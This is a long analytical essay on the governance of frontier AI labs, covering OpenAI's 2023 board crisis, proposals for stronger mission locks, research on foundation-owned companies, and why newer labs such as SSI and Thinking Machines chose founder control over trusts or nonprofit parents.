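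Firing a chief executive is the most drastic thing a board can do. The 2025 letter asked for directors with relevant expertise, their own staff and budget, and prompt answers from management, so that they could deal with problems earlier. According to Kolter, OpenAI's safety committee has since met no resistance when it asked for delays. The public doesn't know which models were delayed or why. In September 2026, Not for Private Gain found no evidence that the committee's part-time members had any dedicated staff. Management may also have accepted the delays because they did little harm to the business.

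None of this would have forced anyone to work for a chief executive they didn't want. An outside board will always be vulnerable to a mass resignation by employees, particularly if a rich company offers them all jobs. That limits the protection a board can provide, but it is a poor reason to prefer having no protection.

The nonprofit's legal status also mattered after the crisis. In May 2025 the chairman of its board announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, following outside pressure that included the letter, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). Because OpenAI had begun as a charity, the attorneys general had a charitable purpose to protect, which they would not have had at an ordinary company controlled by its founder. But the new board had gone along with the plan to give up control until outsiders objected, which suggests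 that the law did more than the directors to preserve the nonprofit's control.

### Law as well as boards

Toner and McCauley drew a similar lesson from their time as directors of OpenAI. They wrote in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024) that they had joined hoping the company's structure could be a model for others, but had concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They thought that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. They stood by their decision to fire Altman but called on governments to start building effective regulation immediately.

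Perrigo (2024) reported in *Helen Toner* that Taylor and Summers, of OpenAI's new board, rejected the two women's account of events at the company. But the case for regulation doesn't depend on who was right about Altman, because nobody disputes that directors with full legal control were unable to enforce their decision.

Toner and McCauley warned that badly designed laws could burden small companies, and that leading labs might shape the rules to protect themselves from competition, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern* (2024). Toner has also called for companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they manage the risks, and for outside auditors to check their work, according to OODA Loop.

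Lévesque (2026) was equally sceptical in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute that compares the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies did. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. Lévesque found that all three say AI is too important to leave to commercial incentives but ultimately settle conflicts in favour of financial interests. The main finding of an earlier summary, *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), is that corporate structure alone does not force companies to keep to their missions. Lévesque expected stock-market listings to increase the pressure for profit, but also to give activists new tools through shareholder campaigns and the stricter disclosure that securities law requires.

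Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of governance structure, especially since they compete with one another and all need enormous amounts of money. A trust or nonprofit might have made a company somewhat more cautious without changing its overall direction. The comparison is evidence against the view that an outside board is enough, but it gives little support to founder control, since founders need just as much money and Alphabet's founders hold supervoting shares.

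If these critics are right, the law should provide much of the outside check on founders. But McDonnell and Rozenshtein list several weaknesses in relying on law. Regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate, companies may move abroad or win regulators over, and governments that want AI for military use may not want to restrain it. Regulators also can't attend every meeting where a lab decides how to test a model.

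Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, OpenAI can face penalties for breaking its own Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026. Because the people who run the company decide how much the framework promises, it still matters who they are. Not for Private Gain found that the framework promised less than OpenAI's older safety policy. For example, it did not require outside testing, and it largely left out models that OpenAI used only internally.

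Several scholars would therefore use law to strengthen boards. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments could appoint one or two directors, who would learn what a lab was doing without controlling it, or could regulate better-governed labs more lightly. They see a serious risk in lighter regulation, because an impressive-looking structure could give regulators a false sense of security and lead them to supervise a lab too little. Lighter rules would be justified only if the board could actually stop the founder, and OpenAI's board appeared able to do so in 2023 but failed.

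## The case for a better-built mission lock

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors gave in to pressure from their own employees and Microsoft, even though no shareholder could vote them out. Some lawyers and investors conclude that the structure protected the board from shareholder votes but not from this kind of pressure, and that a better design might protect it from both.

### Shareholders were not the main threat

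The Harvard Law Review's 2025 chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from a theory about listed companies by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company, planning to raise its profits by polluting. A shareholder with a tiny fraction of the votes can't change the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and sell, even if they want the company to stay clean. Directors who expect this will choose the polluting strategy themselves to keep bidders away.

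Hart and Zingales suggested taking power away from shareholders through defences such as unequal voting rights and boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic took a similar approach. But a private lab does not have many dispersed shareholders whom a bidder could persuade to sell. The Harvard chapter argues that the bigger danger comes from "superstakeholders", essential employees and suppliers who also own a stake in the company's future profits.

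Employees on a salary and suppliers waiting for payment normally want a company to be stable, because they lose if it collapses and gain little if it booms. Startups have little cash and banks rarely lend to them, so they pay in shares. Shares make employees and suppliers more willing to take risks, as investors are, and these groups can also stop the work. By early 2024, OpenAI's valuation in employee share sales had nearly tripled in about a year.

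This diagnosis explains the employees' power better than their motives. Sutskever and Rosie Campbell both gave reasons other than their shares for signing the staff letter. Employees on fixed salaries could have threatened to leave too. Microsoft could have hired them, or cut off OpenAI's computing power, without owning any of the company. Taking away employees' and suppliers' shares might change what they want, but they would have the same leverage.

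### Paying for safety

The Harvard chapter offers two ways to change what employees want. The first is to link their shares to safety. Many companies already grant performance share units, which typically deliver more or fewer shares after three years depending on results. A lab could give employees more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents.

Whoever judges whether the lab met its goals would have great influence over everyone's pay. A board that had drifted from its mission could lower the standard, so the chapter recommends an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Timing is harder to fix, because although three years is long enough to catch a biased product or a copyright violation, a researcher's work might contribute to a disaster decades later. Few people would accept a job that paid them only then.

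Paying the reward in shares also weakens the incentive to meet safety goals if ignoring them would raise the share price. Suppose an engineer will receive 1,000 shares if the lab meets its goals and 500 if it doesn't. At $100 a share, meeting the goals is worth an extra $50,000. But if ignoring them would triple the share price, the engineer would end up with $150,000 in shares instead of $100,000.

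The chapter's other remedy is to borrow money on unusual terms and pay employees and suppliers in cash. A lab that issued a corporate social responsibility bond would not have to repay it if it met its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, reducing existing shareholders' stakes. Either instrument would make drifting from the mission expensive, but the sums would have to be very large. A $100 million bond would not deter a lab that expected to make an extra $1 billion by breaking its promise.

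Few investors would lend that much. Someone who gets nothing back when everything goes well is close to a donor, and OpenAI started selling equity because it could not raise enough from donors. The chapter accepts this limit and also expects some employees and investors to prefer less scrupulous labs that pay more. It concludes that a society that takes AI's risks seriously should not leave them to private arrangements.

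### Variant's design advice

Variant, the investment fund, is more hopeful, and in June 2026 it advised founders on how to build a stronger mission lock. Variant invests in startups, so it has an interest in how much control founders ask investors to give up, but it admits that its suggestions make a company harder to finance.

Its first suggestion is to put a specific mission in the charter. The software company Veeva promises to make the industries it serves "more productive", and the egg producer Vital Farms lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its public benefits. A court would struggle to find that either company had failed to meet such broad goals. A lab could instead promise to release frontier models only after a named safety evaluation, or to keep a defined type of capability out of its products.

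A precise promise is easier to enforce than a vague one, but it is more likely to become outdated. A test named in the charter might be useless for models built two years later, and making the charter easy to update would also make it easy to weaken. A lab could reduce this problem by naming an independent body to choose the tests, but the protection would then depend on who appointed that body.

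Variant also proposes giving the people responsible for the mission a veto, because a board can ignore their advice. The veto would cover a short list of actions, such as selling the company or releasing a model that crosses a defined risk threshold. The lab would attach it to a separate class of shares. Under Delaware law, a company generally can't amend its charter to take away the rights of a class of shares unless that class agrees. If the people responsible for the mission held the whole class, other shareholders could not vote the veto away.

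Careless drafting can still leave a way around a mission lock. The advertising company The Trade Desk required a two-thirds vote for certain changes to its charter, but the clause did not mention moving to another state. In 2024 a Delaware court let the company move to Nevada with a simple majority vote. A lock also has to protect the people who hold the veto, as the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's discovered.

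A veto over a sale would not have stopped Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection, in which the public benefit corporation lost its chief executive and most of its staff. Variant blames the lack of any mission body that could object, but such a body could not have forced the employees to stay. OpenAI's directors had far more power than a veto and still faced the threat of employees leaving.

Writing in The Information after the crisis, Ben Parr, who says he helped separate a for-profit company from a nonprofit, recommended a looser arrangement. The two would have separate boards, and the nonprofit would influence the company's fate but not control it. This might avoid another showdown, but it would leave the nonprofit with only the kind of advisory role that Variant warns against.

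### Control without a reason to sell

Variant also advises giving control to people who gain nothing from a sale. It cites older companies where a trust or foundation has most of the votes but a much smaller share of the equity. The table also includes OpenAI for comparison.

| Company | Who has control | Their power | Their share of the equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | About 77% of the votes | About 28% |
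| Hershey | Hershey Trust | About 81% of the votes | About 8% |
| Patagonia | A purpose trust | All the votes | About 2% |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | OpenAI's nonprofit | Appoints every director | About 26% |

The clothing company Patagonia separates control from profit most cleanly. In 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, gave all the voting stock to a purpose trust and the rest to a nonprofit that funds environmental work. Nobody who controls the company can get rich by selling it. But Chouinard had never taken outside investment, so he had no investors to persuade.

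Hershey, the chocolate maker, supports a school for children in need. Variant credits Hershey's trust with blocking two takeovers, one by Wrigley, which offered about $12 billion in 2002, and one by Mondelez, which offered $23 billion in 2016. The 2002 case is a poor example of commitment because the trust itself had moved to sell Hershey that year to spread its investments, and Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop it. The trustees had complete control and a charitable purpose, but a public official had to defend the company's independence from them.

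The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, which is controlled by a foundation, is the best evidence that a foundation can be patient. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) describes how the company was losing ground to competitors in the 1990s and 2000s, when many drug companies were merging. The foundation's board refused to give up control without clear evidence that a sale would leave the foundation much better off. The company kept working on GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, while rivals including Roche and Eli Lilly dropped similar projects because of severe side effects. Those drugs eventually made Novo Nordisk the largest pharmaceutical company in Europe.

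Variant criticises OpenAI because its nonprofit both controls the company and profits from it, through a stake worth about $130 billion. Yet it praises Novo Nordisk, whose foundation owns a slightly larger percentage of the company. The Danish foundation's rules forbid it to sell its control shares, so a takeover offer can't tempt it, but it still gets richer when the company does. That financial interest suits a foundation whose job is to give money away, but is more awkward for a nonprofit that may need to tell a lab to give up revenue.

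### What researchers have found about foundation ownership

Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations, according to Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), who studied 110 foundation-owned Danish firms. The foundations' directors choose their own successors, nobody can fire them, and their pay does not depend on the firm's profits. Economists would usually expect such directors to be lazy or wasteful.

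Foundation-owned firms have done better than that theory predicts. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) examined 296 listed companies between 2001 and 2020 (4,466 yearly observations). They counted a company as foundation-owned if a foundation was its largest owner and had at least 20 percent of the votes. They matched these companies with family-owned and investor-owned ones of similar size in the same industry, and adjusted for differences such as debt, age and sales growth.

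The foundation-owned companies' return on assets was about 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. For a company with $1 billion of assets, that would be roughly $24 million to $28 million more profit a year, before interest, tax and depreciation. Investors also valued the foundation-owned companies more highly relative to their assets.

Foundations also seem to be steadier owners. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others.

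These results don't prove that foundations improve companies, because founders may be more likely to give foundations companies that are already strong. Schröder and Thomsen argue that such an advantage should fade over the decades, and they saw no sustained decline. But when they looked only at companies that had passed to a foundation within the last 45 years, the difference in return on assets was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that foundation ownership is financially competitive, without claiming that it is better.

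Foundations that own companies also paid for much of this research. The Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations helped fund the international study. Thomsen and colleagues published a correction, *Corrigendum* (2019), because their article had not mentioned funding from nine such foundations. The findings may still be right, but independent studies would make them more convincing.

Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies with one another to see which kinds of foundation did best, a more useful question for someone designing a lock. The Harvard chapter concludes from this research that companies benefit when foundation directors keep some distance from the managers and think of themselves as "virtual owners". It expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees will come to see themselves that way, since they serve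 one-year terms.

### Does this apply to an AI lab?

The companies in these studies were mostly old and already profitable. In the international sample, foundation-owned firms averaged 68 years old, compared with 51 for the others. A foundation that inherits a successful brewery can pay for growth out of profits, whereas a frontier lab has to raise billions of dollars before it earns anything. *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024), a study of 411 listed companies, associates foundation control with better bank loan terms, but that is little help to a startup that can't get a bank loan.

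Outside investors may also weaken the benefits. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies listed on a stock exchange invested less than similar unlisted ones and earned a return on assets about 3.4 points lower. The researchers suggest that pressure from other shareholders may be the reason. A lab with large outside investors would face that pressure from the start.

An even bigger difference is what the foundation wants from the business. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls for income, such as Novo Nordisk and Hershey, from companies it controls so that the business itself serves a social purpose, such as Anthropic and OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring. Novo Nordisk's foundation and its outside investors may disagree about dividends, but both want large profits. The company's risky investment in GLP-1 drugs paid off and never required the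 foundation to turn down money for the public's sake. So the good financial results are very weak evidence that a foundation would stop a profitable but dangerous product.

In IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, Thomsen reports that foundation-owned companies across 28 countries scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than others on environmental, social and governance ratings. Eldar and Ørberg doubt that such ratings measure real social benefit. They note that the foundation-controlled brewer Carlsberg has climate targets much like those of its investor-owned rival Heineken.

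Closer precedents for a mission lock exist, but they are small. Cafédirect, a British company that sells fair-trade coffee and tea, gave a nonprofit a "golden share" with a veto over changes that would compromise its principles. Better Society Capital, a British social investment firm, lets a nonprofit cast 80 percent of the votes and limits commercial investors such as banks to 5 percent. These arrangements show that some investors will accept a real lock, although neither company had to raise enough money to compete with Google on computing power.

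Eldar and Ørberg would require nonprofit boards to be independent of anyone with a financial stake in the business, but acknowledge that OpenAI's board was formally independent and still gave way. They would therefore add public disclosure and a government authority that could investigate a nonprofit and, in serious cases, remove its board. Britain's Charity Commission already has similar powers over charities.

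Such an authority would fill a gap in Anthropic's design. Anthropic's lawyers say that the company and groups of long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. The Harvard chapter points out that shareholders might sue trustees who hurt the company, but probably not trustees who let it make money unsafely. A regulator could act against trustees who did too little, but it would have to decide what developing AI for humanity's benefit requires, which is much harder than checking whether a foundation has paid out its dividends.

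In a 2026 article summarised by Copenhagen Business School, Ørberg and Eldar wrote that OpenAI's revised structure increasingly resembles a European foundation that uses a company's profits for charity. The research on Danish firms therefore fits OpenAI better than it did in 2023, partly because the nonprofit now has more to gain from the company's profits.

### Why founders seldom build one

Variant suggests introducing the lock in stages to spread the burden over time. A founder would begin with a clause requiring more than a simple majority to change the mission, which would barely weaken the founder's position in negotiations with investors. Stronger powers, such as a veto or control by a foundation, would take effect at a later funding round, when the company's models reached a certain capability, or when it listed its shares. The founder would write these steps down at the start and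 make them hard to reverse. Anthropic phased in its trust in a similar way.

The idea of handing over control in stages comes from cryptocurrency projects whose founders promised to do so. Variant, a crypto venture firm, concedes that the results were mixed and that a few large holders often kept most of the votes. Tying each stage to the capability of a lab's AI makes sense, because the lock would strengthen as the technology became more dangerous. But somebody would have to decide when the lab had reached the threshold, and its managers and investors would have a reason to say it hadn't.

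Founders can give away control most easily when their company is new and has few investors, but that is also when it most needs money and when scaring investors off would hurt it most. After several funding rounds, the company may have plenty of money, but its investors will have paid for votes and vetoes that they have no reason to surrender. Every safeguard reduces what those investors can control, and the strongest ones may also rule out the sale from which they hoped to profit.

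Even the simplest safeguard, requiring a heightened vote to weaken a company's mission, is uncommon. Variant cites a 2024 study by the legal scholar Jens Dammann of all 19 public benefit corporations then trading on US markets. Only four had this requirement. Of the other 15, 13 required a heightened vote to change other parts of their charters, so they knew how to write such a clause but didn't use it to protect their missions.

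Investors' resistance can't be the whole explanation. If the reported terms at Thinking Machines are accurate, Murati persuaded investors to put up about $2 billion and give up any chance of outvoting her. A founder with that much bargaining power could probably have asked for a mission veto. The reported terms instead gave the extra power to Murati and the founding team.

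## Whether the OpenAI crisis caused the change

Most AI founders were not giving nonprofits or trusts any control over their companies before the OpenAI crisis in November 2023, so the crisis cannot have changed what most founders choose. Murati and Sutskever both went through it, and as far as outsiders know, neither then gave a nonprofit or a trust any control over their own lab. That doesn't show that the crisis put them off, since most founders were already making the same choice.

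### What earlier labs had chosen

In January 2024, two months after Altman's return, The Information found that only four of the 96 US-incorporated startups in its database of generative AI companies were nonprofits or benefit corporations. Nearly all of the 96 had probably chosen their legal form before the crisis. Andrew Harper, a corporate lawyer at Sidley Austin, said most startups avoid these forms because they "create friction for investors".

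Probably even fewer had given up control, because a benefit corporation can leave its shareholders in charge. If the database included OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Inflection, they would account for all four. Inflection began as a public benefit corporation, according to The Economist's *Non-profit motives*, but Variant found that it had no mission body. That leaves OpenAI and Anthropic, which Weiss also treats as the two startups famous for such structures. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) called OpenAI's structure unique among Silicon Valley startups.

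But the database also covered companies like Puzzle, which makes accounting software and has little reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines have more in common with startups that were building their own large models before the crisis. Eight of the best known were OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection, xAI, Adept, Character.AI, Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral. No reports suggest that Adept, Character.AI, Cohere or Mistral had a nonprofit parent or a trust, but the absence of reports is weak evidence, as it is for Reflection AI and Periodic Labs. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) lists DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that also predate the crisis, as for-profit companies.

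On this count, two of the eight gave an outside body power over the board. If a quarter of new frontier labs made that choice both before and after the crisis, there would be a 56 percent chance that neither SSI nor Thinking Machines would make it, and an 18 percent chance that none of the six post-crisis labs in the earlier table would. If the right comparison is the wider database, where perhaps two of 96 had such a structure, 40 new labs would on average include fewer than one. So the absence of trusts and nonprofit parents since 2023 doesn't need a special explanation, although the numbers are too small to rule one out.

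Founders who had left OpenAI had already chosen different structures before the crisis. Anthropic's founders built a trust, while Musk set up xAI with no outside body to defend its mission. In 2017, Musk had demanded absolute control of OpenAI's planned for-profit company, so he wanted such control well before the events of 2023.

### How founders reacted

The crisis made founders think about their boards. Several told The Information the following week that they had been reconsidering them, talking to their directors and setting new priorities for AI safety. Sasha Orloff, a co-founder of Puzzle, shared a two-person board with an investor. They agreed to speed up the appointment of a third director, whom Orloff would nominate and the investor would approve. This was the usual tie-breaking seat, and it did not give Orloff full control.

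Other founders wanted protection from being fired. Eric Ries, who founded the Long-Term Stock Exchange and advises startups on governance, told the Wall Street Journal that founders had realized "if this can happen to Sam, this can happen to anyone". Swarts reports in *Add 'Getting Altmaned' to the Growing List of Concerns* that demand for Ries's advice rose sharply after the crisis. The protections he recommended included supervoting shares. Paul Yacoubian of Copy.ai, whose marketing software ran on OpenAI's models, first worried that those models would stop working, and then that he might be forced out of his own company even if it was doing well.

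These founders ran ordinary startups with no nonprofit parent, so they were afraid of ordinary boards, and some had been for years. Roger Beaman had lost his job at the first company he started, and when he founded Novel in 2022 he arranged to receive an extra year's worth of shares if he were fired or the company were sold.

Some of the advice founders received after the crisis was mostly about choosing and managing directors rather than taking more control. Kimberly Bryant, an investor whose previous company's board had ousted her, recommended choosing directors carefully, setting clear expectations and limiting their terms, according to AIPressRoom's *Founders*. McKeever Conwell of RareBreed Ventures said boards weren't broken and that "people just don't know how to manage their boards".

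This is good evidence that the crisis increased interest in founder control. But the founders quoted made accounting software, marketing tools and software for electric-car chargers. None was starting a frontier lab, and most described worries rather than changes they had made.

### How investors reacted

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted changes to OpenAI's governance before the crisis was over. "Surprises are bad," he told Bloomberg on the Monday, as Fortune (2023) reported. He was already uneasy in 2022, when he wrote in an email that it made no sense to spend as much as Microsoft was spending on OpenAI "and not have control of destiny", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

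Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, that weekend whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it couldn't. He later told Time that the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust also owed duties to shareholders, so they probably could not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board had done.

A company spokesperson gave a different assurance in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*, saying that the trust could not fire the chief executive even after it had filled three of the five board seats. This was true but incomplete, because the three directors chosen by the trust could fire the chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a repeat of the Altman crisis was possible at the company. In November 2023, however,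 the trust was entitled to only one seat, so Israel's answer held for the time being.

Not every investor was alarmed. Paul Rubillo, who had invested in Anthropic that May, told TheWrap that the company's trust seemed to offer "some level of security". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Time that watching the crisis made him feel that Anthropic's structure "was the right approach". Anthropic kept the trust, and its leaders had as much reason as anyone to learn from OpenAI's mistakes.

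### What Sutskever and Murati have said

Sutskever has testified at length about the crisis without blaming it for SSI's structure. When lawyers asked him in October 2025 why he had left OpenAI, he said he had "a big new vision" that "felt more suitable for a new company" (CTech). He has come closest to explaining the structure in SSI's founding statement, which promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). That sounds like a complaint about running a large business rather than about nonprofit directors.

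Sutskever's testimony at the May 2026 trial suggests two other influences. He again said that donations could not pay for a big enough computer, and likened the effect of more computing power to "the difference between an ant and a cat". Needing more money than donations could provide would be a good reason to start SSI as a for-profit, even without the crisis. He also repeated his criticism of the board's haste and inexperience, and added that it had taken poor legal advice. Someone who believes this could conclude that an independent board was a sound idea and that a better board would have done better. Sutskever hasn't said publicly whether he draws that conclusion.

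Murati is not known to have said publicly why she wanted a decisive board vote or whether she considered a trust. Thinking Machines declined to comment on the reported terms, and Andreessen Horowitz, the lead investor, did not answer Garfinkle's questions about them. There is no direct testimony from the founders of either lab that the crisis made them avoid outside control, so anyone who says it did is inferring this from the order of events. But people don't always explain their motives, and Murati may have had good reasons not to discuss Altman's firing while she was a witness in a lawsuit about OpenAI.

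### Bargaining power and an older trend

Founders were gaining control long before the crisis. After Google went public in 2004 with unequal voting rights, some Silicon Valley founders sought supervoting shares too, sometimes when their companies were very young. Axios' *Startup founders want control but few spring for dual-class stock* (2019) reported that only a minority of startups had them. Chronograph's *Evolution and Innovation in Venture Corporate Governance* says that venture capital investment more than tripled between 2010 and 2021, and that investors competing for the best deals accepted smaller stakes and often less control. By spring 2025, special voting shares were common among founders of hot startups, according to the article in The Information that revealed Murati's unusual terms.

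The AI boom gave a few founders even more leverage. *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's account of recent AI deals, attributes their terms to competition among investors. By mid-2025, private investment funds worldwide held a record $4.63 trillion in uninvested money, and many were under pressure to spend it soon. The terms were mostly not new, but founders asked for several at once, and asked earlier. Google and Facebook went public with structures that kept their founders in control, whereas the most sought-after AI founders now get such terms in their first large funding round.

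Several of the terms Goodwin describes would have been useful to Altman. Founders may control a majority of the board even after they stop working at the company, so a founder who lost the chief executive's job could still decide who got it next. Some founders can also veto the hiring and firing of executives. They use this veto as shareholders, who are generally freer than directors to vote in their own interest. A founder frightened by the 2023 crisis might well ask for these protections, but Goodwin doesn't mention it as a reason for them.

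Goodwin also says that these terms are limited to a narrow part of the market and that standard terms, including the usual investor protections, remain the norm elsewhere. This suggests that bargaining power, rather than fear, is the main explanation, because any founder could read about Altman's firing but only a few could make investors give up control.

### Large first rounds and the hope of a buyer

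New labs also start with far more money than earlier ones did. Anthropic had $124 million at its launch in 2021. SSI raised $1 billion within months of its founding, and Thinking Machines sought $2 billion. Rounds this large help explain why the newer labs, unlike OpenAI, didn't start as pure charities. They explain founder control less well, because investors with $2 billion at risk would normally want more say over how the company spends it.

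Part of the answer may be Don Butler's safety net, the chance that a large company would pay enough for Murati's team to return investors' money. Suppose a fund invests $100 million and has a 2 percent chance of making $3 billion. If it loses everything otherwise, the investment returns $60 million on average. If a buyer always pays enough for the fund to recover its $100 million when the startup fails, the average rises to $158 million, and the fund has much less reason to care who runs the board.

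If Butler is right, we would expect investors to give up votes on most decisions but keep their rights in a disappointing sale. Goodwin reports something very similar. In some of these deals, investors can veto a sale only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their money. EquityZen, a marketplace for shares in private companies, says investors are also writing protections into company charters that require money from hiring and licensing deals to follow the normal rules for paying shareholders.

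Investors have reason to be careful, because the people a buyer would pay for can leave. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that a group of key employees left Thinking Machines in January 2026 and returned to OpenAI. A company that can hire researchers directly doesn't have to repay their former employer's investors. In the example above, if a sale would return only a quarter of the fund's money, the investment would be worth about $85 million on average, less than it cost.

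Butler's argument also doesn't explain why founders in particular got control. An investor who expects to get the money back should be almost as willing to let a trust choose the directors as to let founders choose them. Israel told Time that Amazon and Google, which had together invested about $6 billion in Anthropic by May 2024, held no voting shares.

### Which explanation fits best

The explanations make different predictions, which the table compares with what is known about the newer labs.

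| Explanation | What it predicts | How well the record fits |
|---|---|---|
| Founders feared outside boards | No trusts or nonprofit parents | Fits, but these were already rare; doesn't explain a vote that also overrides investors |
| Founders feared any board | Protection from dismissal by anyone | Fits Murati's reported terms; no similar terms are known at SSI |
| Investors feared another surprise | More seats, vetoes and notice for investors | Fits Microsoft's new observer at OpenAI; contradicts Murati's reported terms |
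| Star founders had bargaining power | Extreme terms for a few founders, ordinary terms for the rest | Fits well; doesn't explain why they chose personal control over a mission lock |
| First rounds became very large | For-profit companies with uncapped returns | Fits; doesn't explain weak rights for investors |
| Investors expected a buyer | Weak votes, but strong rights in a poor sale | Fits the deals Goodwin describes; doesn't explain why founders got the votes |
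| Founder control was already spreading | Similar terms before 2023 and outside AI | Fits, though 100 votes a share goes far beyond the usual ten |

The most informative case is Murati, who reportedly got a board vote that even investors' directors could not beat. A founder worried only about directors with no financial stake could have had an ordinary board of founders and investors. If the crisis influenced Murati, she probably concluded that any board can turn on a chief executive, which is what Ries was hearing from founders of ordinary startups.

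She could also have drawn the opposite lesson, that loyal employees and a powerful supplier protect a founder better than anything in a charter. Altman had no special votes, but he got his job back in five days because his staff and Microsoft wanted him, and she had watched this from the inside.

Bargaining power and the crisis could both have contributed, since bargaining power affects what terms founders can get and the crisis affects what terms they want. With $2 billion on offer, Murati had the leverage to ask for many things, and the crisis may have made secure control more attractive to her. The same could be true of other former OpenAI executives. Founders from Google DeepMind would make a useful comparison, because they raised money in the same market but hadn't worked at OpenAI during the crisis. If they asked for equally strong protection against their boards, the crisis probably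 mattered little, but their terms are mostly not public.

On the available evidence, the new labs would probably have had no trusts or nonprofit parents even if OpenAI's board had never fired Altman. Few founders had chosen such structures before, investors were used to companies without them, and labs needed more of those investors' money every year. The crisis more likely influenced how firmly some founders protected themselves, but Thinking Machines is the only strong example, and even there the motive is a guess.

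## Whether outside control makes it harder to raise money

The practical reason people most often give for avoiding trusts and nonprofit parents is that investors dislike them. If investors do dislike them, even a founder who wanted outside directors might have to do without them, regardless of what happened at OpenAI.

Weiss gives the fullest account of why investors might object to outside control. Venture firms usually secure some say over when a startup sells itself and to whom. They want to stop founders from selling too early for too little, and to force a sale when a company has poor prospects so that they can put the money into a better one. They would lose both powers if outside directors had complete control over a sale.

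Weiss expects investors to ask for a lower share price in return. Suppose a startup needs $20 million. If investors think it is worth $80 million before their investment, they get 20 percent of the company. If the outside directors' powers lead them to value it at only $60 million, they get 25 percent. The other shareholders give up an extra 5 percent of the company, which would be worth $50 million if it later sold for $1 billion.

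Weiss thinks founders will also put less time and effort into a company if outsiders can replace them at any time on "debatable safety or ethical grounds".

### How a cap affects a venture fund

A profit cap causes a different problem because venture funds rely on a few very large successes. Suppose a $100 million fund puts $10 million into each of ten startups. Nine fail, and the tenth grows thirtyfold and pays the fund $300 million, so the fund triples its money. With a cap of eight times the investment, the tenth would pay only $80 million and the fund would lose $20 million.

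OpenAI's original cap of 100 times the investment would have made no difference to this fund. But by 2021 Altman was reportedly talking about caps below ten times, and a fund that needs one investment to pay for all the others would have good reason to refuse those terms. Investors who buy into a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars don't expect thirtyfold growth, so only a low cap would worry them. Weiss adds that employees may prefer a rival's uncapped shares, or ask for higher salaries that leave less money for research.

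An unusual legal form can put investors off before they have looked at the business, because venture firms meet dozens of startups for each one they back. A limited liability company can choose to be taxed as a corporation, but Weiss thinks it will still look like a tax problem at first sight, and the investor may move on. Investors who stay interested have to pay lawyers to rewrite the industry's standard documents. A public benefit corporation causes much less trouble because it is similar to an ordinary corporation.

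Weiss expects the disadvantage to vary between startups. He compares OpenAI's early team to the 1992 US Olympic basketball team, and notes that Anthropic's early funding rounds were ten to twenty times the usual size. In his view, investors will overlook almost anything to back such teams. Investors gained more leverage over OpenAI later, when it needed sums that few could provide. For the median startup, Weiss expects the disadvantage to be significant, but he is reasoning from how venture deals work and doesn't estimate its size.

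### What OpenAI told California

On 15 May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, to defend the company's plan to restructure. They said that "many potential investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds declined to invest" because of its unusual governance.

This is the most direct testimony that outside control has cost a lab money, but OpenAI had a strong reason to stress the harm its old structure was doing, because Bonta could have blocked the restructuring. "Many" is also vague, and could mean several small funds or most of the world's largest investors.

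Press reports described the October 2024 round as oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than OpenAI wanted to take. The lawyers could still have been right, since some investors can refuse even when others want more shares than they can get. But any refusals probably did little to reduce the amount OpenAI raised, though they may have led it to accept a lower price or tougher conditions.

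The conditions are better evidence than the letter because investors tied their own money to them. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, investors could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure as a for-profit within two years. OpenAI was then planning to end both the profit caps and the nonprofit's control, so the deadline doesn't show which of the two bothered investors.

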